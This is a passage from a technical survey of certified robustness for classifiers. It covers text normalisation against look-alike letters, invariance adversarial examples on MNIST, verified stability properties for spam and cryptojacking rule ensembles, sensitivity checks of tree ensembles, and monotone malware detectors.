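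The alternative is to certify one input at a time. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) bound how fast a text classifier's scores can change per character inserted, deleted or replaced, as Lipschitz certificates do for changes to images. On AG-News, a collection of news articles, verified robust accuracy was 38.80% for one edit in the whole text and 13.93% for two. These figures are not directly comparable with those for the encodings, which allow an edit in every word, but only inside the word, and which Jones and colleagues tested on other datasets.

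### Normalising text before classification

Some edits can be undone completely. An attacker can replace a Latin "a" with the Cyrillic letter that looks the same, or insert invisible characters. A person sees no difference, but the classifier receives a different string. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (Mady, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector of AI-written text that first applies fixed rules to each document, which replace look-alike letters, delete invisible characters, strip accents and collapse repeated spaces. If the altered and original texts become identical, the detector must give them the same answer.

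The table shows the share of altered AI-written texts that the detector caught when its threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of human-written texts.

| Training text | Text given to the detector | Look-alike letters | Invisible characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised | As received | 11.05% | 1.12% |
| As collected, including attacked copies | As received | 85.78% | 73.80% |
| As collected, including attacked copies | Normalised | 96.98% | 96.98% |

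The last row's figures equal the detection rate for unaltered text. Normalising the incoming text gave full protection against these two attacks, while training on attacked examples gave only partial protection. Normalisation made almost no difference against the ten other kinds of attack in the test, and detection of paraphrased text ranged from 75.9% to 90.4% across versions of the detector.

Mady and colleagues also advise against normalising the training data, because this turned about a third of the examples in one dataset into duplicates, which they removed. With normalised input, the detector caught 94.52% of texts when its training data was normalised and 96.57% when it was not. That difference is too small to show that normalising the training data makes detection worse, since three training runs that differed only in their random seeds varied by 10.68 points.

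Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, added a similar step, without retraining, to a Polish classifier that flags harmful text such as hate speech. On altered texts, the step raised the average F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, by 6.9 points and cut the number of changed predictions by two-thirds. The edits still changed some predictions, so the classifier was not exactly invariant to them. Górski and colleagues also made the edits themselves, so the result does not show how the step would handle unfamiliar tricks.

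Normalisation can erase real differences. Stripping accents does little harm in English, but in Polish it turns "sąd" (court) into "sad" (orchard). Mady and colleagues tested only English and left open whether their rules would work for other scripts.

### Building the classifier around what an attacker cannot change

Chandrasekaran and colleagues use hard-to-change features to narrow down the possible answers, then use the remaining features to choose among them. In their road-sign system, one classifier predicts the sign's shape from a lidar scan, which measures distances with laser pulses. A second classifier then uses the camera image to choose among signs of that shape. Stickers and paint barely affect the lidar scan, so an attacker who alters only the sign's appearance cannot make the system mistake an octagonal stop sign for a circular speed limit sign. The attacker can still change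 the answer to another sign of the same shape, if one exists.

The first classifier identified the shape correctly 98.01% of the time, and every mistake at this stage makes the final answer wrong. The second classifier used randomized smoothing. At the highest noise level, its certified accuracy was 32.78% on triangular signs and 35.47% on circular signs, compared with 20.41% and 31.69% for a single classifier trained on all signs. Over all signs, however, Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe the certified accuracy of the two systems as comparable.

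The shape is hard but not impossible to change. Simulated movements of about one to three centimetres in the points of a lidar scan fooled the shape classifier in 32% to 98% of attempts, depending on the shape. The threat model excludes such attacks on the grounds that people would notice them.

They also tried groups based on features the attacker could change. For MNIST, they divided the digits into two groups according to how a trained network represented them. One classifier chose the group and another chose the digit, both from the same pixels. The attacker could target both classifiers, and accuracy under attack fell from 87.13% to 84.72%. On CIFAR-10, the same approach raised accuracy under attack from 38.77% to 45.46%, using living things and objects as the groups. Neither system is invariant to anything, because an attacker who can change the pixels can also change the group.

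### When the true class changes

The main objection to invariance is that if a permitted change turns an input of one class into an input of another, an invariant classifier must be wrong about at least one of them. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an invariance adversarial example as an altered input within ε of the original for which the true class has changed but the classifier's answer has not. In an ordinary adversarial example, the classifier's answer changes but the true class does not.

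They tested this on MNIST, where networks can withstand large changes. Their attack looks for the training image of another digit that is most similar to the test digit, after trying small rotations and shifts. It then changes the test digit towards that image as far as the limit allows. They also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results, mixed with unaltered digits, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit.

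| Permitted change | Method | Share of images that people labelled as a different digit |
|---|---|---|
| A few pixels, by any amount (about 26 on average) | automatic | 55% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.3 | automatic | 21% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.3 | by hand | 26% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.4 | automatic | 37% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.4 | by hand | 88% |

When pixels range from 0 (black) to 1 (white), an attacker who can change each pixel by 0.4 can make people see a different digit. The attacker draws new strokes at a brightness of 0.4 and fades the old ones to 0.6. A classifier that first rounds each pixel to black or white would give the same output as before, because 0.4 still rounds to black and 0.6 to white. Rounding, like the codes for words, is an encoding with exact invariance, and it discards changes that people can see.

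Tramèr and colleagues ran these images through a 2019 network proven to have at least 87% robust accuracy at radius 0.4. On the 100 automatic examples at that radius, the network gave the original digit's label 96% of the time, consistent with the proof. But it agreed with the people on only 63% of those images, so many of the answers covered by the proof are wrong. On the 50 images edited by hand, it agreed with the people on 12%, about the same as random guessing among ten digits.

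Networks built to resist attacks did worse than an undefended network on the automatically generated examples that had changed how people classified the image. Binary-ABS and the network in the last column are both designed to resist changes to every pixel.

| Permitted change | Undefended network | Binary-ABS | Trained against changes of up to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few pixels, by any amount | 80% | 47% | 56% |
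| Every pixel by up to 0.3 | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.4 | 51% | 8% | 16% |

The figures are the share of images on which the network agreed with the people. Each row covers only a few dozen images, and the last network had no guarantee against changes to a few pixels or changes of 0.4. Still, networks trained against larger changes consistently agreed with people less often, and even a network trained against changes of 0.2 did worse than the undefended one on examples at 0.3 and above.

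Ordinary test sets don't reveal this failure, because they contain no such images. MNIST's digits are centred and tidy, so crude features predict the class well. For example, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 is a fairly good sign of an 8, and changing each pixel by up to 0.4 barely affects that number. But it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8.

A better measure of distance is hard to find. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance under which inputs of the same class are always closer together than inputs of different classes is as hard as solving the classification task. In one of their photographs, a change of ℓ2 size 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size is imperceptible. A classifier that is robust to all changes of that size must give the pineapple image the same label as the goldfinch, while one that isn't may change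 its label because of the noise.

### Which invariances escape the objection

This objection does not apply to invariance if changing the ignored features never changes the true class. In the worked example, a malicious input remains malicious when an attacker resets the attackable feature. The feature is evidence about the class but does not determine it, so ignoring it lowers accuracy but creates no new errors under attack. The same holds for the author name of a PDF file and for invisible characters in a document, since adding those characters does not change who wrote the document. The pixels of a handwritten digit, however, do determine whether it is a 3 or a 5.

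Ignoring irrelevant features can prevent excessive invariance, where a classifier's prediction stays the same even though the true class has changed. Tramèr and colleagues construct an artificial task in which one feature, equal to 0.5 or −0.5, determines the true class. A second feature, equal to 1 or −1, is almost unrelated to the class in the real world but almost always agrees with it in a cleaned-up dataset. A classifier that reads only the second feature scores well on the dataset and keeps its prediction under changes of up to 0.99, although a change of just over 0.5 can alter the true class. Deleting the second feature forces the classifier to use the first.

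Training on copies of the inputs in which an irrelevant feature varies at random has a similar effect. On MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues added small rotations and shifts, which don't change the digit, to the training attacks. The resulting networks agreed with people more often, but those trained against large pixel changes still agreed with people less often than an undefended network did.

The objection still applies in part to word codes. Most typos leave the meaning clear, but swapping two letters turns "united" into "untied", which is also a word. At least in the version with one code per connected group, the two words must share a code, so that classifier gives the same answer whether a text calls a party united or untied. The coding has a similar effect on "at" and "about", even in unaltered text.

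The road-sign system avoids the problem because its second classifier still reads the image. If the authorities replace a circular 30 sign with an 80 sign, the shape stays the same and the system can report the new limit. For the same reason, an attacker may still be able to use a few stickers to make it read 30 as 80.

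## Spam and cryptojacking classifiers with verified limits on attackable features

Deleting an attackable feature also discards any information it carries about the class. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021) keep such features but limit how much they can change the classifier's score. They trained detectors for cryptojacking pages and for Twitter spam accounts and spam links, and proved that the limits hold for every possible input.

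### Five properties

Each classifier computes a score F(x), and a higher score means that the input looks more malicious. The sigmoid function turns the score into a confidence between 0 and 1:

g(F(x)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−F(x))).

The classifier flags an input if its confidence is at least 0.5, which corresponds to a score of 0.

Stability limits the total influence of a chosen set of attackable features. For all x and x′ that differ only in those features,

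|F(x) − F(x′)| ≤ c.

The developer chooses the constant c. The features in the set may change by any amount, so there is no radius. If c is 0, the features have no effect on the score, just as in a classifier that does not use them. A larger c allows them to change the classification in close cases.

The high-confidence property protects detections about which the classifier is already sure. For all x and x′ that differ only in attackable features,

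g(F(x)) ≥ δ implies g(F(x′)) ≥ 0.5.

Suppose δ is 0.98. A confidence of 0.98 corresponds to a score of ln(0.98/0.02), or 3.89, and an attacker has to push the score below 0 to evade detection. Stability with c = 3.89 means the attackable features can lower any score by at most 3.89, so it guarantees the high-confidence property at 0.98. The high-confidence property does not guarantee this stability, because it does not cover scores below 3.89. Attackable features could swing some scores from 3 to −3, a change of 6, without violating it.

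For the redundancy property, the developer sorts the attackable features into groups and requires the high-confidence property for each group separately. An attacker must then change features in at least two groups to overturn a confident detection. Suppose that an account's profile text forms one group and its posting times another, and that changes to each can lower the score by up to 3.89. Changing both can lower it by up to 7.78, which is enough to overturn a detection with a confidence of 0.98. Only detections with a confidence of about 0.9996 or more are certain to survive.

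Limits on single features add up. If five features can each move the score by at most 1, all five together may move it by 5, which is enough to overturn a detection at 0.98. A developer who expects attackers to change several features at once needs a limit for the whole set.

The small-neighbourhood property lets every feature change, but only slightly. It measures the distance d between two inputs as the largest change in any feature, in units of that feature's standard deviation. For a fixed ε and all x and x′,

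d(x, x′) ≤ ε implies |F(x) − F(x′)| ≤ c · ε.

If follower counts have a standard deviation of 1,000, an ε of 0.2 allows the follower count to change by up to 200 while every other feature changes by up to 0.2 standard deviations.

The fifth property is monotonicity, under which the score can only rise (or only fall) when a given feature rises.

None of these properties requires a reject class. The proof that no useful classifier is locally robust everywhere does not rule them out, because they allow the class to change between two close inputs. They limit how much the score changes between those inputs, or forbid class changes only where the classifier is confident.

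### A classifier made of rules

Chen and colleagues build their classifiers from if-then rules, which are easier to verify than neural networks. Each rule has one or more conditions and a value, and the classifier's score is the sum of the values of all rules whose conditions hold. *Beyond Robustness* (2021), a paper on verifying tree-based classifiers, describes this design as a generalisation of decision tree ensembles. A decision tree applies a series of tests to the input until it reaches a leaf, which holds a number, and an ensemble adds up the numbers from many trees. Each path from the top of a tree to a leaf is one rule.

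The example in the 2021 paper uses two features of a web page. One is whether the page uses WebAssembly, a fast low-level code format that suits mining scripts. The other is the number of web workers, background threads that let a page compute without freezing. Suppose an attacker can easily change the number of workers, and the developer wants stability with c = 2 for that feature. The rule values below are invented to keep the arithmetic short.

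| Rule | First rules | After repair | One more rule | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses WebAssembly | +2.0 | +2.0 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Does not use WebAssembly | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Four or more workers | +1.5 | +1.2 | +1.2 | +0.9 |
| Fewer than four workers | −1.0 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| WebAssembly and two or more workers | none | none | +0.9 | +0.5 |
| Largest change from workers alone | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 2.0 |

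The training loop alternates between adding rules and repairing them:

1. A "booster" adds a group of rules that improves accuracy on the training data.
2. An integer linear program (a search over whole-number variables under linear constraints) looks for a pair of inputs that violates a property.
3. If the program finds such a pair, a "fixer" turns it into a constraint on the rules and retrains them under all the constraints collected so far. The loop then returns to step 2.
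4. If no such pair exists, the property holds for all inputs. The booster adds another group of rules, or training ends.

In the example, the first rules give a page with WebAssembly a score of 3.5 if it has four workers and 1.0 if it has none. The difference of 2.5 violates the limit of 2. The fixer adds the constraint that the value for "four or more workers" may exceed the value for "fewer than four" by at most 2. This constraint excludes every pair that meets the same conditions, such as 60 workers against 3, not only the pair the search found.

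The next rule improves accuracy but breaks the limit again, because the score of a page with WebAssembly now falls by 2.9 when its workers drop from four to none. The new constraint covers all three values that depend on workers, and retraining moves each of them closer to zero.

In the repaired classifier, a page with WebAssembly scores at least 1.4 however many workers it has, so an attacker cannot evade detection by changing the number of workers. A page without WebAssembly scores 0.4 with four or more workers and −1.1 with fewer. A miner on such a page can escape by running three workers instead of four, but the classifier still catches miners that run four or more, which a classifier that ignored the number of workers would miss.

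### How the search covers every input

The search only needs to consider which conditions in the rules each page meets, not every possible number of workers. Let w be 1 if the first page uses WebAssembly, a be 1 if it has at least two workers, and b be 1 if it has at least four. The second page in the pair has its own variables a′ and b′ but shares w, since the attacker cannot change that feature. A page with at least four workers also has at least two, so b ≤ a and b′ ≤ a′.

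The rule with two conditions needs a variable z that is 1 only if both conditions hold. Three linear constraints achieve this: z ≤ w, z ≤ a and z ≥ w + a − 1. The second page has a variable z′ with matching constraints. Before the last repair, the difference between the two scores is

2.0 · (b − b′) + 0.9 · (z − z′).

The program finds the largest possible value, 2.9, at w = a = b = 1 and a′ = b′ = 0. After the repair, the difference is 1.5 · (b − b′) + 0.5 · (z − z′), which cannot exceed 2.0. Every possible page falls into one of six combinations of these conditions, so the result also covers pages with previously unseen numbers of workers.

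Larger classifiers have far more combinations. A classifier with 20 features and nine thresholds for each has 10²⁰. Solvers can skip most of them, but in the worst case the search still takes too long.

When the loop ends, the classifier satisfies the required properties on all inputs, because the last search covered every input and found no violation. However, the loop may not produce a useful classifier. The constraints can always be satisfied by setting all rule values to zero, which gives all five properties, but the resulting classifier gives every input the same answer. Retraining may not find values that satisfy the constraints and keep the accuracy, and each search may exceed its time limit.

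### What the properties cost

Chen and colleagues trained classifiers on about 4,000 web pages, about 40,000 Twitter accounts and 422,672 links. They report that enforcing the properties had a modest effect on performance, even when one classifier had to satisfy several.

The spam-account classifier satisfied all five properties but was less accurate than an unconstrained model trained with XGBoost, a program for building tree ensembles. Its true positive rate (the share of spam accounts it caught) was 5.4% lower, and its false positive rate (the share of genuine accounts it flagged) was 0.1% higher. If these figures are percentage points, it would miss 540 more of every 10,000 spam accounts and wrongly flag 100 more of every 100,000 genuine ones.

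These figures come from data without attacks. The constrained classifier catches more spam overall if attackers can get at least 541 more accounts past the unconstrained classifier than past the constrained one. For a site where spammers rarely adapt, the properties may not be worth the missed spam.

The rule ensembles cannot violate a required property, because the loop continues until the search finds no violation. Training a network to satisfy a property only around its training examples does not give this guarantee, and the cryptojacking network described earlier still violated monotonicity.

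### What the limits depend on

People decide which features are attackable by judging how hard each would be for an attacker to change. If spammers can buy followers cheaply and the developer leaves the follower count off the list of attackable features, stability does not limit how much they gain by buying them. As with the size of a PDF file, the list must also include features that change as a side effect, such as processor time when a miner runs fewer workers.

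A longer list of attackable features protects against more attackers but leaves the classifier fewer features to rely on. The verified limits cannot show which list is right, because the program takes the list as given.

The high-confidence property protects only inputs that the classifier already flags with high confidence. Suppose a detector flags 850 of 1,000 spam accounts in a test, 500 of them with a confidence of at least 0.98. The guarantee covers those 500, or half the spam, but an attacker who can change the attackable features might get the other 350 flagged accounts through. If spammers behave differently a year later and only 150 accounts in 1,000 reach 0.98, the property still holds for every input but protects only 15% of the spam. Measuring this share requires fresh data.

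The share can even be zero. In the web-page example, the highest possible score is 3.4, a confidence of about 0.97. No page can reach a confidence of 0.98, so the classifier has the high-confidence property at that threshold for any list of attackable features, but the property protects no pages. At a threshold of 0.88, which corresponds to a score of 2.0, the property protects pages with WebAssembly and at least four workers.

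As with confidence thresholds, shrinking all the scores makes the stability limit easier to meet without changing any classification. A small c therefore means little unless the developer also reports how large the scores usually are.

The high-confidence property stops an attacker from hiding something malicious, but not from making a rival's genuine account look like spam. Stability limits how far a score can move in either direction, so an account that scores −3 cannot rise above 0 if c is 2.

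*Beyond Robustness* argues that requiring stability over the whole feature space is often too strong, and comes close to requiring that the classifier ignore the attackable features. This is true when c is small compared with the scores, but not in the web-page example, where the number of workers determines the class of every page without WebAssembly even though c is 2.

The paper also calls this kind of guarantee "overly conservative" because it disregards the distribution of the data. The search treats every combination of feature values as possible. Even if no real page could have both WebAssembly and 500 workers, for example, the fixer may lower a rule's value because of such a page, which reduces the classifier's accuracy without any benefit. But the guarantee still holds after the data shifts because it doesn't depend on the distribution.

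### Checking tree ensembles that already exist

Many organisations already use tree ensembles, and several later papers check these models instead of training new ones. Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles*, call a model sensitive to a set of features if changing only those features can take its confidence from at least 0.5 + p to at most 0.5 − p. In their example, two small trees recommend television shows, and raising one feature from 6 to 8 lowers the score from 10.1 to −9.9, which takes the confidence from nearly 1 to nearly 0.

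This test is weaker than the high-confidence property at the same threshold. With p = 0.48, a model passes if no change can take its confidence from 0.98 or more to 0.02 or less. It could therefore pass even if a change lowered its confidence from 0.98 to 0.40, which would overturn the detection. Replacing the 0.02 limit with 0.5 would turn the test into the high-confidence property.

Ahmad and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard even for a single attackable feature, so no known method solves all large cases quickly. Their proof requires trees up to three tests deep. *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles* (Varshney, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to trees only one test deep.

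Their proof uses the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of a given list of whole numbers add up to a target. For example, the numbers might be 3, 5 and 9 and the target 8. Each number gets a tree that adds it to the score if its own yes-or-no feature is on, and adds nothing otherwise. The last tree reads the attackable feature and adds −7.5 if it is on and −8.5 if it is off. If the numbers whose features are on add up to 8, the attackable feature can move the score from −0.5 to 0.5, which changes the class. If they add up to 9, the score is 0.5 or 1.5, and the class stays the same. Since the totals are whole numbers, the attackable feature can change the class only if some subset adds up to 8. A fast way to check sensitivity would therefore solve every subset-sum problem quickly.

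Stability is easy to check for the same trees. The attackable feature appears in only one tree, so it can change the score by exactly 1, whatever the other features are. More generally, if every tree uses only one feature, the largest possible change in the score can be found by taking the difference between each attackable feature's highest and lowest contributions and adding these differences together. A developer can compute this without a solver and use it to guarantee the high-confidence property at a suitable threshold. This method doesn't work for trees that combine several features.

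### Speed on trained models

Ahmad and colleagues' tool, SensPB, gives each threshold in the ensemble a yes-or-no variable, much like a and b in the web-page example. It rounds the numbers in the leaves so that the solver can work with whole numbers, always in the direction that makes a violation easier to find. So if the tool finds no violation, none exists, but a pair it reports may fall slightly short of the required confidence. With 100 trees and the precision they used, each score can fall short by about 0.1. At p = 0.15, a pair that should have confidences of 0.65 and 0.35 might really have 0.63 and 0.37.

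SensPB took about 15 seconds per feature for an ensemble of 50 trees with 784 input pixels. For 100 trees of depth 8 trained on particle-physics data, it averaged about 20 minutes, and some searches reached the one-hour limit.

An older tool, Veritas, treats many questions about tree ensembles as one kind of optimisation problem. One such question in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020) is whether a few features can have a disproportionate effect on the prediction. When Ahmad and colleagues adapted Veritas to their task, it ran out of time or memory on the three largest models.

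Varshney and colleagues' tool, SViM, is faster partly because it ignores leaves that cannot affect the result. If no question on the path to a leaf involves an attackable feature, both inputs in a pair reach that leaf or neither does, so its value cancels out of the difference. In the web-page example, this removes the two rules that depend only on WebAssembly. Dropping these terms makes the sum much shorter and loses no solutions.

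They ran 1,290 checks on models that choose between two classes, including ensembles of up to 800 trees. SViM completed every check within an hour. SensPB timed out on 205, and a standard encoding of the trees as an integer program timed out on 153. On 538 checks of models with more than two classes, SViM finished all of them, while the standard encoding timed out on 256.

In tests with one to five attackable features, SViM became faster as the number grew, because the two inputs have fewer features in common and the solver has fewer shared values to search. To defend against a realistic attacker, a developer needs to check a whole list of attackable features at once, and for this tool that is therefore no harder than checking them one by one.

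### Violations far from real data

A search over all inputs often returns strange pairs. Varshney and colleagues show one from an ensemble trained on handwritten digits, where the model labels one image 3 and the other 8, but both are meaningless blobs. In a second, more worrying pair, both images look like a 3 and differ in only 20 pixels, yet the model confidently labels one of them 8.

SViM can search for the second kind of pair in two ways. One method multiplies the frequencies of the feature values in the data and returns the pair with the highest product. The other finds boxes in the input space that contain no training data, such as "WebAssembly and more than 50 workers", and excludes them from the search. With both methods, the average distance from the data to the nearest violating region fell from 0.57 to 0.17, and the pairs were closer to the data than those from the plain search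 in more than 86% of cases.

Ranking only changes which violation the tool reports, so if the tool finds none, the guarantee still covers all inputs. For a security classifier, excluding empty boxes removes possible attacks from the search. An attacker can build a page with WebAssembly and 51 workers even if the training data contained no such page, so a pass no longer guarantees the property for all inputs.

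### Counting the violations

One pair of inputs that violates a property shows that the property fails, but not how badly. The thresholds in a tree ensemble divide the input space into regions, and every input in a region gets the same score. Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) count the regions where a violation is possible in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*.

In one example, two features with two thresholds each divide the inputs into nine regions. An attacker may move one of the features across one threshold, and the score must not change by more than 80. When the other feature is below 2, moving the attackable feature from below 3 to between 3 and 4 changes the score from 70 to −15. No other allowed move changes the score by more than 80, so two of the nine regions are sensitive.

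Counting is much harder than finding one pair. The tool XCount fixes the possible values of the attackable features, solves each case separately and then estimates how many different regions the cases cover together. In the experiments, the estimate had to be within 10% of the true count with a probability of at least 90%. With 30 minutes and 4 gigabytes of memory for each problem, XCount solved 1,552 of 3,194 problems, and the next best tool solved 721. XCount solved fewer than half of the problems with more than 400 thresholds.

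Naik and colleagues suggest that a regulator could require a credit model to be sensitive on at most 1% of the input space. However, a count of sensitive regions does not measure how many applicants are affected, because some regions contain more people than others. A model with ten sensitive regions out of 1,000 meets the 1% limit, but its answer can still change for 40% of applicants if that many fall into those ten regions. A model can also have thousands of sensitive regions that contain nobody.

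The tests also let the attackable feature cross only one threshold. A web page whose number of workers drops from 60 to none may cross several, and the small changes at each threshold can add up to a change that the count leaves out. The stability property of Chen and colleagues covers any change to the attackable features, including those that cross several thresholds.

Counts of sensitive regions can still help to compare models. Naik and colleagues trained ensembles on census data with different strengths of L1 regularisation, a penalty that discourages large values in the leaves. Stronger penalties reduced the number of sensitive regions with almost no effect on accuracy, but they do not guarantee that no violation remains.

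Varshney and colleagues leave to future work any training methods that reduce sensitivity. Chen and colleagues' training loop already reduces it for rule ensembles, and has to repeat its search after every repair. A faster search could shorten training as well as checking, though retraining would still have to find accurate rules that satisfy the constraints.

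## Monotone malware detectors

Stability limits how far attackable features can move a score in either direction, but a malware author only needs to lower it to make a malicious file look benign. Many changes are also easy to make but hard to reverse. Anyone can add an unused section to a program, but removing file encryption from ransomware makes it useless to its author. Monotonicity, one of the five properties that Chen and colleagues verify and combine, requires that a detector's score never fall when a feature rises, so an attacker who can only add features cannot undo a detection.

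### Scores that additions cannot lower

Write x ≤ x′ if no feature is lower in x′ than in x. A detector with score f is monotone if, for all x and x′,

x ≤ x′ implies f(x) ≤ f(x′).

Monotonicity is weaker than exact invariance because an attacker's changes may raise the score but not lower it. The definition has no radius, so the guarantee holds however many features the attacker adds. It applies only to files already detected as malware. Added features can still push a benign file over the threshold and cause a false alarm.

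Suppose a detector adds 2 points if a program encrypts files, adds 2 if it deletes backups, subtracts 1.5 if it has a help menu, and flags any program that scores at least 3. Ransomware that encrypts files and deletes backups scores 4, but adding a help menu lowers its score to 2.5, so the detector misses it. A monotone detector cannot subtract points for a help menu, so the ransomware still scores 4. However, a legitimate backup tool that encrypts files, deletes old backups and has a help menu also scores 4 and is flagged.

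A monotone detector that flags one file must also flag any file that has all the same features plus others. If a benign program has every feature of a malicious one, no monotone detector can classify both correctly.

### Features that an attacker can only raise

In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (2018), Incer, Theodorides and colleagues built a monotone detector for Windows programs. They started from the yes-or-no features of an earlier detector and judged whether an attacker could easily switch each one on or off. A monotone detector can use a feature unless the attacker can easily do both. If the attacker can easily switch it off but not on, the developer reverses its meaning. For example, an attacker can easily strip a digital signature but cannot easily get one from a trusted company, so the detector's feature is "not signed by this company".

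Incer and colleagues kept eight of 13 categories of features. They dropped the internet addresses that a program contacts, for instance, because an attacker can change them at will. A program can load a library function when it starts or while it runs, and swapping one method for the other would switch one feature off and another on. They therefore used a single feature for both. They also replaced the number of files a program opens with features such as "at least 32 files", since an attacker can open extra files but may not be able to open fewer.

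They trained the detector with XGBoost, which can force tree ensembles to be monotone. When a tree splits on a feature, the branch for higher values must not predict a lower score than the other branch. Later splits could break this rule, so XGBoost passes limits down the tree. If the two branches start with values of 0.2 and 0.8, every leaf under the first must have a value of at most 0.5, their midpoint, and every leaf under the second must have a value of at least 0.5. The ensemble adds up the trees' outputs, and a sum of monotone trees is also monotone.

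The data covered 1.1 million programs from VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products. At each of five dates, Incer and colleagues trained on earlier scans and tested on the next 40,000. The monotone detector caught 61.9% of malware on average, with a false positive rate of 1.0%. An ordinary detector that used all the features caught 74.6%, with a false positive rate of 0.9%. The dropped features and the monotonicity constraint both contribute to this gap, but the comparison does not separate their effects.

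A combined detector recovered most of the loss by flagging a file if either the monotone or the ordinary detector did. In one test it caught 73% of malware at a false positive rate of about 1%, close to the ordinary detector's 74%. The monotone detector alone caught 56%, and adding content to a file cannot undo those detections, but an attacker could still hide the 17% that only the ordinary detector caught.

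Monotonicity does not stop a detector from going out of date. The monotone detector that Incer and colleagues trained in March 2013 caught 57% of malware at first and 44% in June 2014, while its false positive rate rose from 1.0% to 4.6%.

Microsoft deployed monotone models in its antivirus service in late 2018, citing this research. These models catch less malware overall, but they can catch files that ordinary models miss because of benign-looking features, so Microsoft runs both. Microsoft said one of the monotone models blocked malware that no other model caught on about 200,000 devices a month.

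Microsoft's models ignore digital signatures because some malware authors obtain valid ones by impersonating registered companies. Incer and colleagues reduced this risk by trusting only well-known companies that had signed at least 100 benign programs and no malicious ones in the study's data. An attacker who stole such a company's signing key could still lower a program's malware score.

### Networks with non-negative weights

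A simple way to make a neural network monotone is to forbid negative weights. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, set every negative weight to zero after each training update. If the activation functions also never decrease, as with ReLU, raising an input to any layer can never lower its output. Features that indicate a benign file end up with a weight of zero.

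The experiments covered two malware detectors and two spam filters. The n-gram detector checks which six-byte sequences a file contains, and MalConv is a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes. The attacker had full knowledge of the model and added bytes to malicious files or words to spam messages.

| Detector | Accuracy without attacks | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| N-gram | 95.5% | 100% |
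| N-gram, non-negative | 91.1% | 0% |
| MalConv | 94.1% | 95.4% |
| MalConv, non-negative | 89.4% | 0.6% |
| Spam filter, 2006 data | 96.5% | 100% |
| Spam filter, 2006 data, non-negative | 82.6% | 0% |
| Spam filter, 2007 data | 99.7% | 100% |
| Spam filter, 2007 data, non-negative | 93.6% | 0% |

Adding seven words was enough to evade the ordinary spam filters on the 2006 data, and four were enough on the 2007 data. The malware detectors lost accuracy mainly because they missed more malware. MalConv's detection rate fell from 97.2% to 88.8%.

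The 0.6% came from a flaw in how MalConv handles short files. It pads every file to the same length with a special end-of-file value, and training had made this value a weak sign of malware, probably because the malicious files in the training data were smaller on average. Adding a section, even one filled with random bytes, replaced some of the padding and so lowered the score. The network's weights satisfied the constraint, but the added section lowered one of the network's inputs.

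The guarantee also does not cover packing, which compresses or encrypts a program to hide its contents. Fleshman and colleagues suggest running such programs in a sandbox and applying the same constraint to their behavior. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* proposes this for execution logs, so that a new line in a log can never lower the malware score and an attacker gains nothing by adding harmless activity.

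Non-negative weights rule out many monotone functions. Liu, Han and colleagues (2020) point out in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* that a ReLU network with such weights is always convex, so its score cannot level off. If raising the number of deleted files from 0 to 10 adds 2 points, raising it from 10 to 20 must add at least 2 more.

They instead train a network with weights of either sign and penalise it wherever the score falls as a chosen feature rises. A solver then searches the whole input range for the lowest slope in any of these features. If that slope is zero or more, the network is monotone everywhere. Otherwise they increase the penalty and train again. The exact search becomes impractical with around 1,000 on-or-off variables, so they check deeper networks two layers at a time, which is enough because a chain of monotone functions is monotone. On three classification datasets,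 none of them about malware, their networks were 0.1 to 1.6 percentage points more accurate than networks with non-negative weights.

### Ordering programs by what an attacker can do

Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, put these ideas into a general framework. Let M be the set of transformations an attacker can apply to a program without breaking it, such as adding a section. Write P ≤_M P′ if some sequence of these transformations turns program P into P′. Some pairs of programs are not comparable, because neither can be turned into the other. If the attacker can undo a transformation, the relation holds in both directions.

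A detector first computes a list of features φ(P), then a score f(φ(P)), and flags the program if the score reaches a threshold τ. It is robust if, whenever P ≤_M P′,

f(φ(P)) ≥ τ implies f(φ(P′)) ≥ τ.

A detector is robust if both its features and its classifier are monotone (Proposition 1). No transformation in M can lower a monotone feature, so P ≤_M P′ implies φ(P) ≤ φ(P′). A monotone classifier then gives f(φ(P)) ≤ f(φ(P′)), so a score that has reached τ cannot fall below it.

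A monotone classifier is not enough by itself, as MalConv's padding showed. Percentages cause the same problem because adding content to a file can lower them. If 100 of a file's 1,000 characters are the letter "x", adding 1,000 other characters cuts the share of "x" from 10% to 5%, while the count stays at 100.

Interchangeable system calls are another example. Gimenez and colleagues suppose that an attacker can replace a call to CreateFile, which opens a file, with the equivalent CreateFileEx. A detector might add 1 point for each CreateFile call and 0.2 for each CreateFileEx call, and flag programs that score at least 3. Malware with three CreateFile calls scores 3, but it escapes with a score of 1.4 if the attacker replaces two of them, even though the classifier is monotone in both counts. A single feature that counts both calls would stay at 3, just as Incer and colleagues' merged feature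 for imported functions stays on when an attacker switches loading methods.

### Every robust detector has a monotone form

Conversely, any robust detector can be rewritten as a monotone classifier applied to a processed version of its features (Proposition 2). For example, the only feature can be the detector's own verdict, with 1 for "malicious" and 0 for "benign". Robustness means that no permitted transformation can change a 1 to a 0, so the feature is monotone. The rule "flag the program if the feature is 1" is also monotone and gives the same answers as the original detector.

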